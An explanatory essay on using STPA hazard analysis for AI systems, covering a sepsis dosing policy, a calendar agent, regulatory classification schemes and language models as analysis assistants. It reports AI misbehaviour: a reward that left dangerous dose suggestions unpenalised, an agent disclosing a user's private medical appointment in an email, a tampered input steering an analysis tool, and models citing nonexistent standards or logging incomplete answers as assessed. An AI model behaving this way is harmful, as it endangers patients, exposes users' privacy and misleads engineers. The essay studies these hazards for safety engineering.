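The conclusion follows only if the template fixes some of the answers in advance. Suppose a hospital's form for "AI systems" has fields for who labelled the training data and how the clinician will interpret the output. The form suits the sepsis alert, but it wouldn't prompt an analyst studying the insulin agent to ask about the reward or who can stop an overdose overnight. STPA's four steps leave all of this open, so the argument is a stronger objection to such forms than to STPA.

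### A firmer claim about the same three cases

The 2024 version of the PHASE paper made a more modest claim. In its abstract, Rismani and colleagues asked whether opacity, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs called for significant changes to STPA, and concluded that its concepts and steps "readily apply" with a few adaptations. They named the three kinds of model but did not claim in the abstract that each requires different work from the analyst.

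The revised abstract adds that the challenges arise to differing degrees across paradigms. The introduction calls these differences "central rather than incidental" and says the cases were chosen to expose them. It also describes the cases as spanning three paradigms and three interaction modes.

The account in their supplement fits this poorly. The image generator came first, as part of the comparison between FMEA and STPA, so the researchers can have picked at most the two medical cases to bring out a contrast. They also keep the older tone in their conclusion, where they still write that STPA's concepts and steps "apply readily" to AI. The revision adds no new case, so the firmer claim is a new interpretation of the same evidence. The new interpretation may well be better, but the three cases cannot confirm it.

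According to the revised paper, the cases all follow the standard STPA steps but differ in how the analyst decides what counts as a loss, where to draw the boundaries, which parts act as controllers and what makes an action unsafe.

### If the steps stay the same, what is special about AI?

A sceptic could accept all of this but argue that any two systems differ in these ways. An analyst who moves from a nuclear plant to a car ferry also has to define new losses, boundaries and controllers, but that doesn't mean ferries need their own version of STPA.

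Recent applications to language models mostly support the sceptic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) defines controllers, process models and unsafe control actions much as the *STPA Handbook* does. Its glossary adds the term "trajectory" for the request and context that a language model receives, including the conversation so far. The term is useful, but STPA already covers this information as part of the context of an unsafe control action.

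*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform safety analyses. The controllers include the model, a set of validators, a gate that controls exports, and an on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The paper presents these as hazards that classical STPA never raises, yet it finds them by applying the four classical types of unsafe control action.

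RL-STPA is the best counterexample, because Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the control structure with subtasks, arguing that a policy learned end to end is a black box. They also treat "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action, rather than examining each command the drone's network issues, and apply the four types of unsafe control action to it. The agent may fail to avoid an obstacle, avoid one that is not there, react too late, or react too weakly.

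The reason for this change is an opaque network that issues a long stream of small commands, not reinforcement learning. The insulin agent also learns by reinforcement, but its dose is a single number that an analyst can examine directly. A car that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers would cause the same difficulty as the drone, although its training is supervised.

The sceptic is therefore right that the learning paradigm does not change the STPA procedure. Separate templates are still justified because certain hazards recur within each paradigm, so the analyst knows some of what to check before seeing the system. If the system learned from labels, the analyst should check for label leakage. If it learned from a reward, the analyst should ask which dangers the reward fails to penalise, and if it learned from a large collection of text or pictures, what the filters removed.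 Engineers keep separate checklists for pumps and electrical equipment for the same reason, even when they use one method to analyse both.

### Cases that break the pairing

The PHASE cases also cannot separate the effects of paradigm and mode, because each paradigm appears with only one mode. Comparisons with the image generator also involve a different field of use. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that three cases can't represent all of AI, but separating the two effects would require cases with other combinations of paradigm and mode, not just more cases with the same ones.

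| | A person decides | The software acts alone | A person uses it as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Sepsis alert (PHASE) | Automatic emergency braking | An app that identifies a plant from a photograph |
| Reinforcement learning | AI Clinician, which suggests doses for sepsis | Insulin agent (PHASE); delivery drone | A chess program that a player uses to prepare for a match |
| Generative transformer | ChatGPT suggesting diagnoses to physicians | Calendar agent sending an email | Image generator for a storyboard (PHASE) |

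The plant app and the chess program are only illustrations, while the other entries come from published studies.

Moving to a neighbouring cell by changing only the human's role can change the hazard analysis. In the earlier example, the sepsis alert gave 40 correct and 95 false alarms in 1,000 assessments. If the hospital let the same model order antibiotics for the same infants by itself, each false alarm would start an unnecessary treatment. The physician would no longer appear in the control diagram, and a false alarm would be an unsafe control action instead of a possible cause of one. Alarm fatigue would no longer apply, because nobody would be there to tire of the alarms.

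Automatic emergency braking, a test case for DeepSTPA, is a real supervised-learning system that acts without the driver's approval because the driver has no time to give it.

### A learned policy that advises doctors

The AI Clinician is a more useful case because it overlaps with both medical cases in PHASE. Like the sepsis alert, it concerns sepsis and leaves the decision to a clinician, though its patients are adults. Like the insulin agent, it uses reinforcement learning to choose doses.

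Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but too much of either is harmful and experts disagree about the best doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes how the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Its developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states. For each block, the system suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. The original reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

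In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined what the system would do in four dangerous situations. They used AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for machine learning, instead of STPA, but their scenarios resemble unsafe control actions because each combines an action with a context. Blood pressure in the table is mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury.

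| Action | Context | How often doctors did this in that context |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 54% of 29,089 data points |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less, with signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 54% of 661 |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, with more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated and high pressure in the central veins | 37% of 9,409 |

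Doctors chose one of these actions at 21,489 of the dataset's 984,269 data points. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, about 7 per cent fewer. The researchers then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each such action, a figure they found by trial and error. The new policy chose a dangerous action at 18,929 data points, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

That is an improvement, but the penalty removed only 1,150 of the AI's dangerous suggestions. As in the insulin experiment, the original reward did not fully reflect the dangers. This loss scenario is the same whether a clinician reads the dose or a pump delivers it, so the analysis here depends on the learning paradigm rather than the human's role.

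The AI Clinician and the sepsis alert give the human the same role but use different learning paradigms. Developers can check a sepsis alarm against a later blood culture, but nobody can check in the same way whether a patient would have survived on the dose the AI Clinician suggested, because the patient received a different dose. For this reason, Festor and colleagues did not assess patient outcomes. They did estimate the value of each policy, at 99.5 for the original, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for the doctors', but they calculated these values from the rewards, so any error in the rewards also affects the values. An analyst drawing the developers' control loop would therefore find that it lacks important feedback about how patients would fare on the suggested doses.

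All four scenarios concern doses that are too small or too large, and none concerns timing, which is one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. A patient's blood pressure can collapse ten minutes after a suggestion, and a system that learned from four-hour blocks of data may be slow to react. Some of the contexts are also too coarse. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may leave low pressure untreated in a patient who is dying. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had ended, but they acknowledge that some probably remained.

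The 2026 review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* still describes the AI Clinician, which learned from past records, as an influential methodological example, but the system is not evidence about routine care.

### What the doctor changes

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the research group on the physician's role. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI suggestion, and could then change their prescription. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made two of each physician's six unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. Finally, the researchers asked whether the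 physician would stop the suggestion if a machine were about to carry it out.

Physicians would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe suggestions (63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (44 of 152). For another 9 per cent of the unsafe suggestions, they asked for a second opinion instead. If the software had acted alone, all 76 unsafe doses would have reached the patient. With a physician able to intervene, 13 would have, or 6 if every second opinion led to the right decision. These counts use the same suggestions, so the difference between them is direct evidence that the human's role matters. The difference probably overstates the benefit on a real ward, because the physicians had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme.

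The physician also adds new loss scenarios. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe suggestion to accepting it. A control diagram with only the AI, the physician and the patient would leave out this influence. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians, who looked at the AI's screen more when the suggestion was unsafe but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. Designers who add explanations as a safeguard therefore can't assume that people will look at them when the advice is wrong.

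The learning paradigm and the human's role interact, so an analyst who examined each separately would overestimate the protection that physicians provide. The retrained AI Clinician makes a dangerous suggestion at 1.9 per cent of data points, and in the other study physicians fail to stop 17 per cent of unsafe suggestions. Multiplying the two rates implies that a dangerous suggestion gets through at about 0.3 per cent of data points, but this assumes that physicians are equally likely to stop any dangerous suggestion. The AI learned from the decisions of the same profession that is supposed to check it. Doctors in the records often left very low blood pressure untreated, and a doctor is unlikely to object when the AI suggests what they would have done anyway.

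### A calendar agent, from losses to a formal check

In the cases so far, the analyst takes the human's role as given. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat the role as a choice developers can make after looking at the hazards. Their example is an agent, a language model that can use other software to carry out a task. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

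A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent proposes moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the meeting participants about the change and mentions the appointment. Each tool works correctly, but combining them causes harm.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the stakeholders and turn what each values into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. Other participants value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause these losses and write two requirements:

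- REQ1: Emails about an event contain only its essential details, and leave out private information unless the user has authorised it.
- REQ2: When the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other participants.

A language model may follow such requirements most of the time, but nobody can prove that it always will. The researchers therefore turn them into specifications that a separate program can enforce:

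- SPEC1: The details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. An email must not contain anything that is private to its recipient.
- SPEC2: Every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each participant.

SPEC1 restricts where information may flow, and SPEC2 restricts the order of actions. One way to write SPEC1 in symbols is to let A(d) be the set of people who may see a piece of information d. The agent may send d to a recipient r only if r ∈ A(d). If d draws on two other pieces, d₁ and d₂, then:

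A(d) ⊆ A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂)

Only people allowed to see both pieces of information may see a result that draws on them. The user and Bob may see the details of the meeting, but only the user may see the appointment. A sentence saying that the meeting moved because of the appointment draws on both, so the program would block it from Bob's email. The program only has to recognise that Bob is not attending the appointment, not that the appointment is embarrassing.

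But taken literally, SPEC1 also blocks the new time. The agent chose three o'clock because of the appointment, so the time derives partly from private information, yet SPEC2 requires an email about the change. To resolve this conflict, the study allows the user to confirm that the new time is not private, or the software to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers:

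| Tier | What the enforcing program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | After a change, each participant must get one email |
| Allowlist | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first notification to each participant after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email should include private information |

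Developers can choose how strict to be. The most cautious policy the researchers describe blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent normally has to list events to find a clash, so under this policy it could never send the notification that SPEC2 requires. The researchers also suggest asking for confirmation before emails to outsiders but not before internal ones. In their example the email goes to colleagues, so this rule would not have caught the disclosure, and the blocklist would have to catch it.

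The enforcing program needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, so that every tool must have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the program prompts the user.

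The researchers checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model contains the execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined each hazard as a true-or-false condition, such as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the policies were absent, but found none once they were added. Harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants, were still possible with the policies in place.

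This check did not involve a language model, and it proves a property of the design only up to the length that the analyser searched. It assumes that the labels are correct and that every tool call passes through the enforcing program, which the researchers have not yet built.

The hazard analysis behind it is also less thorough than a full STPA, because the study goes from losses to harmful behaviour without drawing a control diagram or applying the four types of unsafe control action. If an analyst applied those types to "send email", "too early" would cover notifying people before the calendar has accepted the change. "Provided" would cover an agent that moves a meeting four times in a minute and, as SPEC2 requires, sends four rounds of emails.

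Neither specification refers to how developers trained the model, and both would work just as well for a scheduling program with hand-written rules. The language model matters because it could put anything it has read into an email, and developers can't rule this out by inspecting the model. The human's role differs from one control action to the next. The user was in the loop for the new time, which they approved, but nobody reviewed the email. To limit alert fatigue, Doshi and colleagues would ask for confirmation only where a decision could lead to a loss.

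### When one system fits several labels

The calendar agent fits more than one cell of the grid. A current agent is typically a transformer trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, so it belongs in two rows. It also belongs in two columns, because it may ask before one action and not before the next. If the most important new systems fit several cells, the categories may not be worth keeping.

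They remain useful for individual control actions and training stages, and knowing which stage produced a behavior can affect how developers fix it. Suppose the agent tends to explain why it has moved a meeting. It may have learned this from ordinary emails, where people often give a reason, or from a later stage in which raters preferred friendly, detailed messages. If it came from the ratings, developers can change how they score the messages. If it came from the emails, they can hardly remove every such email from the training text, so restricting what the agent can send makes more sense.

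One drawback is the amount of work. An agent with 20 tools has at least 20 control actions, each with its own mode. The developers also may not disclose how they trained the model, and analysts have little experience to draw on. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the use of STPA on frontier AI as recent.

### Two existing classification schemes

Standards bodies and regulators have also had to decide whether to classify AI by its technology or by the human's role. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems. Its example classification scheme has two axes.

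The technology axis has three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are enough only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known additional methods are enough.

These classes do not correspond to the learning paradigms. A simple linear model whose parameters engineers can analyse and verify may be Class I, while a deep neural network is more likely to be Class II or III, even if both learn from labelled examples. This supports the earlier finding that a model's size and architecture affect its opacity more than the kind of training does. The report also classifies each component of a system separately, so the software library beneath a neural network can be Class I even when the network is not.

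The other axis is how the AI is involved in safety. At level A, it is part of the safety-related system in operation. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D it has no effect. Levels A and B each have two versions, depending on whether automated decisions are possible.

A note to the classification table allows only offline learning at levels A to C, so the system must not keep learning while in use. An insulin policy that adapts while it doses a patient would probably break this rule. Elsewhere the report is less strict and advises careful consideration before anyone uses online learning at these levels.

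The scheme leaves the human supervisor to a separate discussion, which includes a warning that a person can add risk. In its example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, but the driver doesn't know why and takes over. STPA would record this as an unsafe control action by the driver, with missing feedback as a cause. The scheme would exclude most losses caused by an image generator, because it defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment.

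The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead bases its levels on the relationship between the AI and the person using it. They apply to aviation, but cases from other fields show how they work:

| Level | The AI's part | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user and without a link to decisions | None of the cases here |
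| 1 | It supports a person's analysis or decision | Sepsis alert; AI Clinician |
| 2 | It decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Calendar agent moving a meeting with the user's approval |
| 3 | It operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Insulin agent; calendar agent sending an email |

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency divides the levels further. At Level 3A, for example, the AI makes the decisions but people can override them. An analyst using STPA would still have to check whether people have enough time and information to do so.

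EASA uses the learning technique mainly to set the scope of its guidance. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, that proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, including by supervised learning. In a separate concept paper, EASA has proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3. These extensions are separate questions, because a reinforcement learning system that only advises a pilot would be at Level 1, and a supervised one that acts without a pilot would be at Level 3.

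## How reliable and how complete such an analysis is

Analysts can miss hazards whether they classify AI systems by technology or by the human's role. Completeness, reliability and usefulness are easy to confuse when judging a hazard analysis. An analysis is complete if it includes every hazard and every way the system could reach it. A method is reliable if different analysts who apply it to the same system find the same hazards. A method is useful if applying it makes designs safer.

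An analysis can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose there are 30 ways an infusion pump could harm a patient. If two analysts list the same 10, they agree perfectly but miss the other 20. If each lists 15 and no item is on both lists, they disagree completely but together cover all 30. Even a complete list doesn't make patients safer unless the manufacturer changes the pump.

Supporters of STPA often make claims about its completeness. Leveson and Thomas's claim that the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) are provably complete means only that every UCA fits one of them. An analyst can still go through all four types for the nurse's rate setting and never think of a double-strength bag. Google engineers go further in a December 2024 article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, where they describe STPA as a comprehensive way to find all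 the scenarios in which a controller would break a safety requirement. Rismani and colleagues write that UCAs define "all possible cases of inadequate control" within a boundary, but also that the types of loss scenario they identified are not exhaustive.

### Comparisons with older methods

No one has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers compare methods instead. In one case study, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the result with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment process, which includes fault trees and FMEA. They found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson developed STPA, and a single example can't show how well other analysts would do with either method.

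In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA with people who had not invented the methods. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them apply the methods to three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and the TCAS aircraft collision warning system. They measured how many different software safety requirements the students identified with each method and how long the students took.

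The students identified more requirements with STPA but needed more time. Their ratings of how applicable, understandable and easy the three methods were did not differ significantly. The result on time contradicted Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's prediction that STPA would also be the most efficient method. It also conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's report that STPA costs less than older methods, although experienced analysts may well work faster than students.

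The experiment is better evidence than a case study because the researchers controlled who used which method. However, they measured the number of requirements, so a method that produced ten minor requirements would score higher than one that produced only one requirement, even if that one prevented a crash. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also developed XSTAMPP, a software tool for STPA, so they had some stake in the method.

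### The two studies that led to PHASE

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues first interviewed machine learning practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of safety engineering methods such as FMEA and STPA. Practitioners particularly liked that STPA starts with harms and lets them map a complex system. But their companies often assessed such risks ad hoc, and the researchers concluded that adopting the methods would require organisational changes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites two further obstacles from earlier research: the time and paperwork required, and developers' lack of expertise in safety engineering.

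Interviews like these can show whether people are willing to use a method, but not what they would find with it, so the researchers next compared FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models. This comparison became the image generator case in PHASE. The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each of the three boundaries, using the same interviews, workshop and background research. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours. The FMEAs produced lists of possible failures, each with a score, and the STPAs produced UCAs and safety requirements.

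Both methods uncovered social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to do so. In the PHASE supplement, Rismani and colleagues judge STPA to be the more structured of the two and credit it with finding hazards that come from how a company organises development and builds a model into a product.

Because one analyst applied both methods to the same information, neither method benefited from a more skilled user. But the analyst began the second analysis already knowing the failures listed in the first, so the two sets of results are not independent. The researchers also say they did not conduct a full analysis with either method. Their comparison supports the claim that both methods can reveal social risks, but it is weak evidence that STPA reveals more of them.

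### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Experts and co-authors checked the PHASE hazards, which were also compared with the literature. These checks are good at catching mistakes but less good at catching omissions, because a reviewer who reads a plausible list tends to judge only what is on it. The literature also doesn't help with new hazards, such as the language filter that removes words too new for it to recognise.

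The researchers used the pilot with students to improve the guideline's wording, not to measure reliability. To measure reliability, they would need to give several analysts the same system and compare their lists. They could measure completeness by comparing a list with later accidents, but neither medical system was in service, so there were none to compare.

Rismani and colleagues accept that the results depend on the analyst's views and values. They add that the method is flexible enough for an analyst to include social factors, but also for a less careful analyst to leave them out. To address this, they propose that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their lists.

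Comparing lists can also give a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and software engineers have borrowed it for inspecting code:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards (n₁), another finds 15 (n₂), and 10 are on both lists (m). The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If that analyst also found half of all hazards, the total (N) is about 30. Together the two analysts have found 25, so about 5 are still missing.

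The estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both have the same training and overlook the same difficult hazards, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. This is a good reason to choose analysts with different backgrounds, as Rismani and colleagues suggest.

Matching the lists is itself difficult because people describe the same hazard in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the study that applies STPA to a language-model tool for safety analysis, compares two items by the words they share:

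similarity = words in both items / words in either item

The tool leaves out common words such as "the" and counts a similarity above 0.4 as a match. It treats "the nurse sets the usual rate for a stronger bag" and "the nurse programs standard flow with a concentrated bag" as different hazards because they share only "nurse" and "bag" out of ten different words, a similarity of 0.2. When the researchers instead used a language model that compares meanings, the match rates for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. A published figure for agreement between analysts therefore means little without the rule for matching hazards.

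Another proposed remedy is an industry standard for what a good PHASE analysis looks like, with the guideline's worked example on COMPAS as a starting point. That example would need editing first, because some of the hazards it lists are actually causes.

Control diagrams capture joint decisions and social influence poorly, and adding more analysts would not solve this. Analysts who all use these diagrams may leave out the same thing, and their agreement would then look like evidence that nothing is missing.

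### Why the numbers of unsafe actions are not comparable

The three PHASE cases have totals of 33 UCAs for the sepsis alert, 47 for the image generator and 17 for the insulin device. These totals are a poor basis for judging the cases, because the insulin figure covers only one boundary, while the other two cover three each. The researchers also had much more information about the image generator than about the sepsis alert, and an analyst with more information can think of more ways for things to go wrong.

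The totals also depend on how finely the analyst divides the control actions. If "set the insulin dose" is one action, there are four types of UCA to consider. If the analyst splits it into setting the amount and setting the time, there are four for each action, or eight in total, even though the device is no more or less dangerous.

The PHASE guideline suggests starting with a diagram that has four or five control actions, which gives 16 to 20 combinations of action and UCA type. The seven boundaries with published totals have between 9 and 22 UCAs each. These totals probably reflect the size of the diagrams more than the danger of the systems.

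### What the method costs and whether designs improve

Google's engineers use STPA to prevent software outages and have reported how much time it takes. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* (2025), Klein describes a planned system for marking closed roads on Google Maps. Colleagues had already approved the design when he asked the developers to spend an hour and a half on STPA. They found three flaws and wanted to continue. In the end, five engineers spent 27 hours in total and found seven flaws. Those hours included fixing the flaws, which only required changing the design document because nobody had built the system yet.

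One flaw was that the software would update the map by comparing each list of closed roads with the previous list and adding any new closures. Suppose the second list includes a street closed for a parade, but the software fails to add it to the map. The third list includes the same street, so the comparison shows no change and the software never tries again. Drivers then receive directions through the parade. In STPA terms, the software's process model was the previous list, which could differ from the map.

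This is evidence that the analysis is useful, because the developers changed the design to remove flaws that an earlier review had missed. The evidence would be stronger if a second team had spent 27 hours on an ordinary review of the same design, since any method would probably have found some of the flaws given more time.

The developers analysed only about a fifth of the control structure. Klein says his colleagues rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. Snover contrasts this with the approach taught at MIT, which he associates with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem. Google deliberately accepts a less complete analysis to get results sooner. That may be sensible for a map, but it would be hard to defend for an insulin device, where the unexamined four-fifths could include the cause of a fatal overdose.

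| Analysis | Time | Scope or result |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator, by Rismani and colleagues | 30 to 36 hours, one analyst | Three boundaries; 47 UCAs |
| Road closures, by Google | 27 hours, five engineers | About a fifth of the control structure; seven design flaws |
| Automated manufacturing process, from the *STPA Handbook* | About 300 hours, team of eight | A new industrial process |
| Google's most complex systems, in the USENIX article | Some weeks of engineers' time per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios across the analyses |

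The hours do not measure the same work. The image generator's exclude the interviews, and the road system's include the repairs.

The USENIX article also describes a 2021 outage at Google. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice of the pending change, and the reduction caused a significant outage.

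The engineers show how STPA leads to this scenario. Reducing a quota below what a service needs is a UCA, and wrong feedback is one of the standard causes analysts look for in step four. However, the engineers already knew what had caused the incident, and finding a path to an accident is much easier after it has happened. A fairer test would give analysts the original design without telling them about the outage.

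Other claims about usefulness are harder to check. The engineers say they dealt with the hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage, and *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) reports that using the method during design has prevented major incidents. Both claims are plausible, but some of those scenarios might never have occurred anyway. Comparing outages in similar systems designed with and without STPA would provide better evidence.

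Learning the method takes time beyond the hours in the table. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day workshop on drawing control structures. The participants made a solid start, but the instructors found it very difficult to teach them how much detail to include. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. Only about half of those registered came, and most of them enjoyed it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

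Rismani and colleagues likewise accept that PHASE takes time and expertise, so they provide step-by-step instructions, templates and a worked example. Holthaus's experience suggests that written guidance alone will not be enough, because the control structure was hard to learn even with instructors present. Rismani and colleagues also warn that a company has to value safety and pay for the work.

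### Why STPA gives no probabilities

In an FMEA, the analyst rates how severe each failure would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the three ratings. On scales from 1 to 10, a failure rated 8, 3 and 5 scores 120. The team can then deal with the highest-scoring failures first. An STPA produces scenarios and requirements but doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

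Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random in the way a valve does. In the Google podcast, Klein gives a more practical reason, which is that an accurate probability requires a great many samples. A standard calculation shows how many. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

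To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 uses without a failure. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in that many uses would be about 5 per cent. If developers then update the model, the testers have to start again.

The argument is weaker for a machine learning model than for the organisation around it. A company can run thousands of prompts through an image filter in an afternoon and count the errors, but it can't measure in the same way how often a product team will forget to update the filter's threshold. Analysts can therefore use STPA to identify dangerous contexts and then measure how often the model fails in them, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did with their drone.

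Teams still have to decide what to fix first. Klein's team considers how many ways a loss scenario can occur, but gives more weight to how much it would cost to prevent. The number of ways can be misleading. Suppose one loss can occur in ten ways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, and another can occur in only one way, with a 1 in 100 chance a year. The second loss is about 100 times as likely. A team that ranks scenarios without probabilities is still guessing how likely they are, even if it treats them all as equally likely.

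### Language models as assistants

Much of an STPA is going through long lists, which language models can do quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Producing the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards, leaving 50, while a person supervised how broad each one should be.

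The language model identified some hazards that the researchers say they would not have anticipated, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. But it also listed 145 losses, far more than the PHASE guideline's maximum of ten, and suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, which would come to between 500 and 750 for all 50 hazards. The model made these lists easy to produce, but someone still has to make the important decision of which losses matter and which hazards to pursue. The researchers chose to pursue three hazards, none of which concerns a hiker's physical safety: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent.

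*Who Analyses the Analyser?* measures how much the results depend on the model by having five language models analyse an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The tool makes every model cover all four UCA types for each control action, so the gap arose earlier, in step two. The totals imply that GPT-4o listed about 11 control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. If a model leaves a controller out of the diagram, the analysis will miss that controller's unsafe actions, however carefully the model completes the table.

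Repeated runs with the same model were more consistent. The researchers reran four of the models with different random seeds, and in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the number of UCAs was at most 12 per cent of the average. Runs with similar totals may still produce different UCAs. The wording of the input also affected the total. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, the original 227-word description led to 48 UCAs, while a 66-word description led to 60 and a 490-word description of the same components led to 80.

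Language models also introduce errors that a human analyst would be less likely to make:

- They cite safety standards that do not exist or do not apply to the system.
- They write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".
- They present one model's answer with unjustified confidence.
- Without extra software, they leave no record of which prompt and which version of the model produced a result.

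To reduce such errors, the researchers gave the models 21 rules, such as marking every cited standard for checking and putting a measurable condition in every requirement. They tested the rules on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, scoring each response from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of requests with fully safe responses rose from 10 to 80 per cent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Even with the rules, a fifth of the requests led to a faulty response, so a person has to check the output.

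In the infusion pump, brake and drone analyses, DeepSeek-V3 returned incomplete answers for eight UCAs. The tool recorded these as "not applicable" in the table and noted the problem in its log. An engineer who read only the table could wrongly conclude that those eight actions had been assessed and found safe.

The researchers had no assessment by practising safety engineers to compare with the tool's results. The total of 183 unsafe control actions is therefore evidence that one model was more thorough than another, but it does not show how many of them an expert would accept or how many hazards an expert would add.
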